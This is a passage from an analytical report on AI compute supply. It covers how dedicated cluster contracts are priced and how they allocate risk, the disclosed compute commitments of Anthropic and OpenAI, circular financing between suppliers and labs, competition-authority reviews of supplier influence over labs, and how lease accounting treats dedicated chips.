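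Heim and colleagues respond that suppliers already hold most of the data they would need and can estimate how much computing a lab uses without reading its code. They suggest that a supplier should report to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, rather than send in all its measurements. This would limit what officials learn, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about competitors. A supplier may collect power and traffic readings only to fix faults, and a duty to verify would give it a reason to analyse them for signs of a rival's progress. Heim and colleagues also accept that some technical readings could expose details of a customer's data.

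Smaller customers have more reason to object when the rules cover everyone. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal applied to all foreign customers of US cloud companies, and a federal advisory committee on telecommunications had criticised the idea as ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American suppliers abroad. Egan and Heim's threshold avoids most of these objections because only a few large companies would reach it. Privacy laws such as the EU's also protect people much more than companies.

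Foreign labs may fear the US government more than the supplier. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A lab in an allied country might move its training elsewhere if it expected the US government to get its records. Heim and colleagues propose that the supplier could report to the lab's own government instead. Suppliers would also have to exchange information to catch a lab that splits its training between them, but Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors.

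Confidential computing, which hides a lab's work from the owner of the chips, might eventually solve part of the problem. It can also produce a signed record of selected facts, such as how much computing a run used or whether it included a certain dataset, which the lab could give to a regulator without showing anyone the data. In 2024, however, nobody had fully validated these methods in production, and they were less advanced for training runs than for finished models. The lab would also have to agree to use them, particularly on a dedicated cluster where it chooses all the software.

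## How dedicated capacity is priced and who bears the risk

Contracts for dedicated capacity usually have to specify both a price per chip-hour and who pays if the chips sit idle, the cluster is late, electricity prices rise, or newer chips make the old ones less valuable.

### Five ways to pay

With hourly rental, the supplier bears nearly all of these risks. It buys the chips before it knows who will use them, and a customer can leave as soon as its job is done or another company offers a lower price. The customer's main risk is that no chips will be available when it needs them.

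A lab that reserves capacity pays for particular machines over a fixed period, so it loses money if they sit idle. The price is also fixed, so the lab pays more than the market rate if prices fall, and the supplier earns less than the market rate if they rise.

A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimum can apply to particular machines or to everything the customer buys from the supplier. Amazon's ten-year agreement with Anthropic, for example, covers several generations of chips. As Amazon installs newer chips, Anthropic can presumably move its work to them, and Amazon then has to find other users for the old ones.

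Under a build-to-order lease, a company builds a data center for one lab, which rents it for years and often pays the electricity bill. The lab can lease the building and the chips separately. Anthropic does this through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It secures space in dedicated facilities early but waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). This limits the risk of ordering the wrong chips, but Anthropic still has to pay for the space.

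A supplier can also accept shares in the lab, or part of the lab's revenue or profits, instead of some of the cash. The supplier then earns little if the lab fails, even if the cluster was in use every day. Google and Amazon have a two-step version of this arrangement with Anthropic, in which they buy its shares for cash and it buys computing from them.

| Structure | Idle chips | Delay | Power costs | Chips' loss of value |
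|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, until it raises its price | Supplier |
| Reserved capacity | Lab | Both | Usually the supplier | Lab during the term, supplier afterwards |
| Take-or-pay minimum | Lab, up to the minimum | Both | Usually the supplier | Supplier, if the lab can move to newer chips |
| Build-to-order lease | Lab | Both | Often the lab | Lab during the lease, owner afterwards |
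| Shares or a share of profits | Mostly the supplier | Mostly the supplier | Mostly the supplier | Mostly the supplier |

These arrangements are typical, but a contract can assign any of the risks differently. Delay usually hurts both sides, because the supplier has spent money on the cluster but can't charge for it yet, and the lab has to postpone its work or rent chips elsewhere.

### What a chip-hour costs

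Suppose an infrastructure provider buys 100,000 chips at $50,000 each, including the servers around them, and uses them for four years. The hardware costs $5 billion. Four years have 35,040 hours, so each chip costs about $1.43 per hour if customers use it all the time. If they use it only 60% of the time, the cost rises to about $2.38 per hour of use.

The assumed price is realistic. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the data-center company IREN bought $5.8 billion of servers for a 200-megawatt project for Microsoft. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts could power at most 144,000 chips. The servers therefore cost at least $40,000 per chip.

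In addition to the servers, IREN paid $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for its data center, about half what the servers cost, although the building should last longer. Electricity matters less. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 2 kilowatts, and power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the supplier pays 14 cents per chip-hour. Doubling the power price would add another 14 cents, much less than the 95 cents the supplier loses when use drops from 100% to 60%.

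Suppose the supplier charges $2.50 per chip-hour. If it rents the chips out by the hour and sells 60% of the available hours, it earns about $5.3 billion over four years, which barely covers the hardware and probably doesn't cover the building, power and staff. If a single lab signs a take-or-pay contract for the whole cluster at the same price, the supplier earns $8.8 billion however much the lab uses. A lab that uses only 60% of the hours pays about $4.17 for each hour it uses and takes on the $3.5 billion loss that the supplier would otherwise have borne.

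The contract makes an even larger difference if prices fall. If the hourly price halves after two years, the supplier still earns $8.8 billion with the contract but only $3.9 billion without it, which isn't enough to pay for the chips.

This protection depends on the lab's ability to pay. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, points out that a minimum entitles a supplier to payment but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Lenders charge higher interest for this risk. IREN pays about 7.1% on its borrowing for the Microsoft contract but 9.0% for customers without an investment-grade credit rating.

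### The price of a shorter commitment

Market prices in late 2026 depended heavily on how long the customer committed. The table uses prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected from suppliers' disclosures. The last column converts them to prices per chip-hour, assuming 100 kilowatts per 72-chip rack. Actual racks use more, so the real prices per chip-hour are higher.

| Commitment | Contract | Price per megawatt per year | Price per chip-hour, at least |
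|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million | $6.30 |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million | $3.20 |
| Five years | Nvidia, from IREN | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | $2.90 |
| Five years or more | Average for the data-center company Nscale | $13.5 million | $2.10 |
| Five years | Microsoft, from IREN | $9.7 million | $1.50 |

Part of the difference is unrelated to contract length, because the suppliers signed at different times, for different chips, with customers of different credit quality. CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips, raised its prices by about 25% in July. It also renewed a contract for A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for three years at roughly its usual one-year price, which is a counterexample to the link between contract length and price.

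Under the June terms of its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or about $5.27 per chip-hour. That is well above the 2024 H100 price of a little over $2, though some of SpaceX's chips are newer. Google agreed to pay SpaceX more than twice as much as Anthropic, about $11.46 per chip-hour. Anthropic and Google can each end their deals with 90 days' notice.

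At $5.27, the supplier in the example would recover the cost of its hardware in 13 months of continuous rental. But the June terms guaranteed SpaceX only about six months, so it still risked not finding another customer afterward. A high price partly compensates for that risk.

Anthropic paid more for this flexibility in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term commitments. It said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on this computing and on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme.

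Suppliers earn a thinner margin on long contracts. Microsoft will pay IREN about $48 million per megawatt over five years, while IREN's building and servers cost $43 million to $45 million per megawatt, before power, staff and interest. IREN's profit therefore probably depends on what it can earn from the site and the old chips after Microsoft's contract ends.

### What Anthropic has signed

The best public evidence on such contracts is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned share sale. The table uses the amended figures reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and the exit rights Zinner describes.

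| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for a breach by Microsoft, or in part for capacity it hasn't delivered |
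| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

The first three are take-or-pay contracts, with minimums set in dollars rather than in chips or megawatts. If Anthropic spent only $80 billion with Amazon over the term, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion, subject to some adjustments. Needing less computing than it expected would not release it from this obligation.

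The SpaceX figure is a maximum, because either company can end the agreements early. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. If either company gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, the later one would end around the end of May 2027. Anthropic would pay at most $18.6 billion for those six months, less than a sixth of the maximum total. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (May 2026) also described a total that assumed neither company would leave early.

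Other commitments are less firm. Anthropic has agreed to buy more capacity on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, delivery and other conditions, and does not include this amount in its table of obligations. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centers.

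Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases by November 10, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion was due within a year of September 30. In its previous amendment, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of its commitments, almost a quarter of the total at the time, could still end because a party had a right to terminate or a supplier had not yet secured money, facilities or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't get the lease for its building.

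Delay is a risk for the lab even if it doesn't have to pay for missing capacity. SpaceX could give notice in January 2027, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027. Anthropic might have to give up one cluster before the replacement is ready.

### What is public about OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has no comparable filing, so outsiders know mainly the announced totals. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts at face value, including some amounts that are only upper limits. The largest are about $300 billion with Oracle and an October 2025 commitment of $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud. For most of the total, the companies haven't disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel.

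The Oracle contract runs for five years, according to Scott (2026), which averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was approaching an annual rate of $50 billion at the end of September 2026, according to a Financial Times report. To pay Oracle and its other suppliers, OpenAI needs either much more revenue or a lot of investors' money.

Oracle has to borrow and build before most of that money arrives. On November 20 it said it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, following a $20 billion sale of debt and shares. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's unusual warning that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Oracle also said that the Abilene campus was nearly complete, that it had all the permits for its next site, at Shackelford in Texas, and that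 it expected to hand over the first racks there within weeks.

OpenAI also signs long contracts with smaller suppliers. TensorWave will provide 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). CoreWeave, another OpenAI supplier, depends on a few large buyers. Its largest customer, which it identifies only by a letter, accounted for 30% of revenue in the September quarter, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

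### Asset specificity

A supplier that builds for one customer may also face demands from that customer for a lower price later. This risk arises when the asset is *specific* to the customer, meaning it is worth much more to that customer than to anyone else. In 1978 the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained why this weakens the owner's bargaining position. The owner can refuse a bad price before building, but afterwards it is better off accepting any price above what the next-best customer would pay. The first customer knows this and can threaten to leave unless it gets a discount.

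Suppose a lab pays $2.50 per chip-hour for the 100,000-chip cluster, and the best alternative customer would pay $1.50. The lab could try to push the price down to just over $1.50, which would save it almost $1 on each of 876 million chip-hours a year at the supplier's expense. Klein, Crawford and Alchian expected companies to protect themselves with long-term contracts or by owning the asset they depend on, and AI companies do both.

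The key figure is the price the next customer would pay, which was high in late 2026. Colossus 1 had gone from one lab to another within weeks, and CoreWeave could still rent out A100s for another three years. Short-term customers were paying about four times as much per megawatt as Microsoft had agreed to pay IREN. If Microsoft had threatened to leave its contract, IREN might have welcomed it, provided its lenders agreed.

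At these prices, the customer has more reason to worry that the supplier will drop it. Nvidia has made $36 billion of commitments to support AI cloud companies, and it warns that those companies can stop supplying Nvidia and "sell to third-party customers at more advantageous rates". Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short contract term in their deal.

Standard chips don't entirely remove the problem. The economist Oliver Williamson used the term "dedicated asset" for general-purpose capacity that a supplier would not have built without the prospect of large sales to one customer. His definition depends on why the supplier built the capacity, not on who may use it. Many other customers might each want a small part of it, but if the large customer left, the supplier could have far too much to sell at once.

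The owners of the largest clusters would struggle to replace a customer, because hardly anyone could take over a contract worth $3.1 billion a month. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the contract value that AIStockWire tracks, so if one of them stopped paying, the other would be the most obvious replacement and could ask for a low price. A lab is also most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and other labs would be cutting back at the same time. SpaceX gave an assurance that it could easily find another customer, but explicitly based it on the shortage of computing capacity.

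Custom design adds to the supplier's risk only if another customer would have to pay to change it. The size of the cluster is probably a bigger problem. A supplier can reduce its risk by asking for a prepayment that the customer loses if it leaves. IREN's recent customers prepay 45% to 55% of the cost of the chips, while Microsoft prepaid about a third.

### Circular financing

Many of the companies that sell computing to AI labs also own shares in them. In March 2026, Google signed its current hosting agreement with Anthropic and agreed to buy about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares. In April, Amazon signed a computing contract with Anthropic and agreed to buy about $5.0 billion of its shares. Critics call this circular financing, because the supplier's money can come back to it as revenue. The supplier's sales then look like evidence of demand, although it has funded some of them. If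 the lab fails, the supplier loses both an investment and a customer.

Google and Amazon appear to be paying for only a modest part of Anthropic's spending with them. The $15 billion is about 6% of the $231.3 billion that Anthropic must spend with the two companies. They have also offered up to $35 billion more, on conditions. Amazon's share becomes available as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. If Anthropic got the full $35 billion, the total would be $50 billion, still about a fifth of the minimum spending. These figures exclude investments from earlier years and the revenue Anthropic earns from both companies, which buy its models for their own use or products.

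Money also circulates between suppliers and their customers in other ways. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it a credit line to pay the rent. Nvidia received rights to buy up to 30 million IREN shares in connection with supplying chips, and it rents computing from IREN. CoreWeave's customers have become a major source of its finance, advancing it $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its operations brought in (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured debt for now, and one analyst calls it "a structurally challenged business" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

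On November 26 the Bank of England warned that AI financing could affect the wider financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that this figure includes existing debt and promises such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses.

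Doubts about a lab's revenue can spread to its computing suppliers, as happened on a small scale on October 8. The Financial Times reported that day that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was nearly $50 billion, while investors had been working with about $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell by as much as 8% and Oracle's by 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in another *Adding It Up* article. The gap between the revenue figures came from a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners, not from a loss of customers.

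Suppliers reply that customers want more computing than anyone can deliver. Global Data Center Hub agrees that demand is "not in question" and says the bottleneck is power. The evidence for a shortage in 2026 is strong. Customers are paying very high prices for short contracts, and old chips are still in use. Anthropic's quarterly revenue also grew from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, far more than its suppliers' investments could explain.

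But a shortage in 2026 is a poor guide to demand in 2033 or 2036, when the longest of these contracts end. It also doesn't address the Bank's main concern, which is how far losses would spread if demand fell. Oracle doesn't expect to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year. If there is a slump before then, Oracle will need OpenAI to keep paying through it.

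## Whether supplying the computing gives influence over the lab

A lab that can't get enough computing elsewhere has a good reason to keep its supplier happy. Without threatening to switch anything off, the supplier can put pressure on the lab by delivering the next cluster late, giving scarce chips to another customer, or refusing to let the lab buy from a competitor. If the lab gives up a product or a business deal to avoid this, the supplier has influenced it through supply, which it can do without owning any shares in the lab.

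The supplier's influence depends on the lab's alternatives. Suppose a lab needs 100,000 more chips within six months, and a new cluster would take two years to build. If another company has a suitable cluster ready, the lab can turn down its supplier's demands. If nobody does, or if the lab's contract forbids it from buying elsewhere, refusing could delay the lab by a year and a half. The supplier also needs a threat it can carry out without breaking the contract or hurting itself more than the lab.

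Besides providing computing, the cloud companies that supply the leading labs usually have other ways to influence them. Shares may carry votes, a board seat gives a say in major decisions, and a licence to the lab's technology lets the supplier build products with it even if the two fall out. When a lab gives way to a supplier that has several of these, it can be hard to tell which one caused it to do so. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain have examined all of them in the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic.

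### The American study

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements and related internal documents. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A year later its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (FTC, 2025).

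The labs promised to spend a large part of each cloud company's investment on that company's services. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the spending, but internal documents suggested that more than one of the companies saw the two as linked.

The agreements also limited what the labs could do with others. OpenAI had publicly agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. At least one agreement barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company could advise the lab's leaders, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions, though some companies used these rights more than others.

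Several agreements gave the cloud company access to the lab's models or training methods. One cloud company saw weekly revenue figures, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. Such information could add to a supplier's influence, because knowing how much computing a lab will need, and when, helps it judge how hard it can bargain.

The FTC staff also looked at how hard it is for a lab to switch cloud providers. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and a note in its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. A lab that left Amazon's Trainium chips would have to rewrite the software that works directly with them, because Amazon's development tools run only on its own chips. A lab that rents Trainium chips by the hour has the same problem on a smaller scale.

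The staff's argument about custom design is weaker. They suggested that other developers might struggle to adapt their models to the 2020 supercomputer because Microsoft had designed it for OpenAI. They gave no technical evidence for this, and Microsoft was renting out the same types of chip and network to other customers at the time.

The study is also limited to three partnerships and to company documents from no later than September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff blacked out many details and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, so readers can't always tell which lab had accepted it. The staff did not collect evidence from rival labs or cloud companies, and they said they were not offering a legal or economic analysis.

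Two of the FTC's commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". This is a fair criticism of the predictions about competition, but it does not affect the findings on spending and exclusivity, which come from the companies' own documents and public statements.

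### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

In 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. A new contract in January 2023 required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy the capacity, according to a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (CMA, 2025). OpenAI also had to run all its models and services on Azure.

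OpenAI's need for computing grew quickly, and in January 2025 the companies loosened these terms. Microsoft now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, meaning that OpenAI had to give it the first chance to supply that capacity and could buy only the shortfall elsewhere. Microsoft separately allowed OpenAI to build more capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training, which made the Stargate venture possible. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

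A right of first refusal still gives a supplier some power. OpenAI had to show Microsoft what computing capacity it needed before it could go elsewhere, and a competing supplier might hesitate to plan a data center for OpenAI if Microsoft could choose to provide the capacity instead.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up this right to keep competitors out, and in return OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The new agreement was part of OpenAI's restructuring, which left Microsoft with about 27% of the company. OpenAI's API stayed on Azure.

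Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in 2026. In June, Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that the rewritten agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. In July, Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, according to Malik (2026) in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*. By then Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor, had invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

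### The British test

British merger law covers more than outright takeovers and recognises three levels of control over a company. An outsider has *material influence* if it can affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. It has *de facto control* if it can decide that policy, and *legal control* if it owns a controlling interest. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

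The CMA can review a deal that takes the buyer to one of these levels for the first time or from one level to a higher one. The target's sales in Britain must also exceed a threshold (£70 million when the CMA examined Anthropic), or the two companies must together account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service there. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is complete and public.

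A contract to supply computing can give the supplier material influence over a lab if it makes the lab dependent enough. The CMA considers this particularly likely if the supplier has exclusive rights. An exclusivity clause can have this effect even if the lab uses only ordinary cloud servers. A dedicated cluster adds to the dependence mainly because a replacement takes so long to build.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said at the time, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The offer was credible partly because Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. The board took Altman back four days after dismissing him. The CMA began investigating Microsoft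 and OpenAI in December 2023, and later concluded that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven events, since OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board.

The CMA found that Microsoft could use its position in computing to exert "a high degree of influence" over OpenAI. Most of the evidence is blacked out. One partly visible passage describes how Microsoft made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with certain companies that used other clouds, but what Microsoft did is hidden from the public.

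OpenAI's account of Microsoft's influence changed during the investigation. In December 2023 it denied that Microsoft had even material influence. By September 2024 it was telling the CMA about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI was also negotiating with Microsoft over its restructuring, so it had a reason to complain about Microsoft's power. But the CMA had read both companies' internal documents and did not need to rely on OpenAI's account.

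The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft did not have de facto control over OpenAI. OpenAI had found other investors and computing suppliers, and had made a deal with Apple. The January 2025 changes were particularly important to the decision because they made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing.

Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA could no longer review how Microsoft had acquired that influence. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. In 2025 it could act only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control, and it found that Microsoft had not.

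### Anthropic's partnerships

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that the partnership did not give Google even the lowest level of control over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and its rights to be consulted were similar to those of other investors. The CMA also found that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on one company, buying computing from both Amazon and Google and selling its models through several channels. Anthropic and Google were in close contact, but mostly about technical matters.

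The finding about Google is evidence that close technical cooperation doesn't automatically give a supplier power over a lab's business. But it is only weak evidence about Amazon, which was Anthropic's main supplier. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) left open whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's British sales were too small, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies reached the 25% threshold, so it had no power to review the partnership regardless of Amazon's influence.

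| | Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Google and Anthropic, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Over $13 billion, with limited voting rights | $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares and convertible debt |
| Say in management | No director; regular contact between senior executives | Right to consult and advise | Right to consult and advise |
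| Rights to technology | Exclusive licence, with exceptions | Non-exclusive licence | Non-exclusive right to distribute models |
| Computing supply | First refusal on new capacity; exclusive for the API | Main supplier, not exclusive | Not exclusive |
| CMA's finding on influence | High material influence, but not control | Undecided | No material influence |

The size of a contract matters too. The CMA found that Microsoft's agreements with the French lab Mistral were too small to make the lab dependent on Microsoft, according to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*.

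None of the three decisions means that a supplier controlled a training run. The British test is about a lab's commercial behaviour, and the CMA accepted that OpenAI decides for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue. To hold Microsoft vicariously liable, a copyright owner would still need evidence that Microsoft could supervise the copying. Pressure on OpenAI not to work with a competitor's customers, for example, would not show that Microsoft had any say over which books went into the training data.

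### The $92 billion plan

More evidence about Microsoft's motives came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by creating a for-profit company, and that Microsoft had helped it do so.

Planning documents from early 2023 showed that Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the $13 billion it had invested. Nadella testified that the investments had "worked out well because we took the risk". In January 2025, FTC staff had given the same figure as the reported limit on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits, so Microsoft may have been planning to reach that limit.

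The target is good evidence that Microsoft had a lot of money at stake in OpenAI's success, but not that it used computing to control the company. It could even be evidence against this, because withholding computing and slowing OpenAI down would have put Microsoft's own $92 billion at risk, and OpenAI would have known this. Microsoft could still have applied pressure in ways that did OpenAI little harm, such as objecting to a deal with one of Microsoft's competitors.

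The trial did not settle how much power Microsoft had. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft.

### Several suppliers and very large customers

The labs depend much less on a single supplier than they did in 2023, since OpenAI and Anthropic now each buy computing from several companies. If one supplier makes unreasonable demands, a lab can place its next order with another.

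Suppliers have also come to depend on the labs. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox did. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue appears to be even larger, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Microsoft would not want to lose a customer of that size over a minor disagreement.

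But the two companies don't depend on each other equally. OpenAI's annual revenue was approaching $50 billion at the time, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. If OpenAI paid Microsoft the whole $10 billion, that was at least four-fifths of OpenAI's quarterly revenue but only a ninth of Microsoft's. Microsoft would also keep the chips if OpenAI left. One of the cloud companies in the FTC study noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the partner's capacity or use it itself.

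A lab can have more influence over a smaller supplier than the supplier has over the lab. This may be true of OpenAI and Oracle because Oracle, although it owns the machines, has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI.

Having several suppliers protects a lab only if one of them has spare capacity. Anthropic and SpaceX, for example, have the same right to end their agreements at short notice, but during a shortage SpaceX can threaten to do so more credibly because it has other uses for the chips. Anthropic would have three months to replace hundreds of thousands of chips, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft might not be able to supply them in time.

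The other suppliers may also have interests of their own. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and now owns part of OpenAI. Microsoft supplies both labs and is free to compete with them using its own models. If either company runs short of chips, it will have to choose whether they go to a lab it supplies, a lab it partly owns or its own engineers.

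## What companies must disclose about these arrangements

Much of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from documents that companies publish for investors. Accounting rules are relevant because accountants often have to decide whether a customer has bought a service or taken control of a particular machine.

### The accountants' test for a dedicated machine

The American standard on leases, ASC 842, and its international counterpart, IFRS 16, have almost the same definition. A contract contains a lease if it meets four conditions:

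1. It covers an identified asset, such as a building or a particular set of racks. Part of a machine's capacity doesn't count unless it is nearly all of the capacity.
2. The supplier has no *substantive* right to substitute another asset. A right is substantive only if the supplier could use it in practice throughout the term and would gain financially by doing so. Replacing broken parts doesn't count.
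3. The customer gets substantially all of the economic benefit from the asset during the term.
4. The customer decides how and for what purpose to use it.

Suppose a lab rents the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier pricing example for four years at $2.50 per chip-hour and runs its own software on it. The supplier would lose money by moving such a large job to another building, so it has no substantive right to substitute other chips, and the contract contains a lease. The lab owes about $2.2 billion a year. At 9% interest, with payment at the end of each year, those payments are worth about $7.1 billion today. The lab records a debt of that size and a matching "right-of-use" asset. Both figures would be smaller if the lab separated out the part of the price that pays for electricity and staff.

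Under the American standard, a supplier accounts for a lease that covers most of an asset's remaining life much like a sale on credit. The four-year lease covers the chips' whole assumed life, so the supplier would remove them from its balance sheet and record the money the lab owes it instead, even though it still legally owns them. With a two-year lease, it would probably keep the chips on its balance sheet and record rental income.

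A lease also counts as a sale if the asset is so specialised that the supplier would have no other use for it once the lease ends. This is the closest accounting comes to a test of bespoke design. A cluster that can change hands as easily as Colossus 1 would not meet it.

Suppose the lab reserves 10,000 chips of a given type, and the supplier may move the lab's work between buildings to fill them efficiently. If the supplier can do this cheaply, the contract has no identified asset and is a service. If the lab needs all 10,000 chips on one network and the contract lists the racks, the contract probably contains a lease. When a customer can't readily tell whether the supplier's right to substitute other chips is substantive, both accounting standards require it to assume that the right isn't.

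The start-up that rents 64 chips for two weeks normally has no identified asset. Even if it had one, it could leave the lease off its balance sheet because the term is 12 months or less.

| Contract | Lease? | Lab's balance sheet | Supplier's balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster for four years | Yes | Right-of-use asset and debt of about $7.1 billion | Money owed by the lab replaces the chips |
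| Reserved block, supplier free to move the lab | Probably not | Nothing, apart from prepayments or unpaid bills | Chips |
| Reserved block in listed racks | Probably | Right-of-use asset and debt | Chips, or money owed by the lab if the lease is long |
| Hourly rental | No | Nothing, apart from unpaid bills | Chips |

A supplier that treats its contract as a lease has concluded that the lab decides how to use the machine. If a copyright owner claimed that the supplier could have supervised the training, the supplier could cite that conclusion in its defence. The conclusion would be limited evidence, because the supplier might still have had the power to stop the training.

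### Where a contract appears in the accounts

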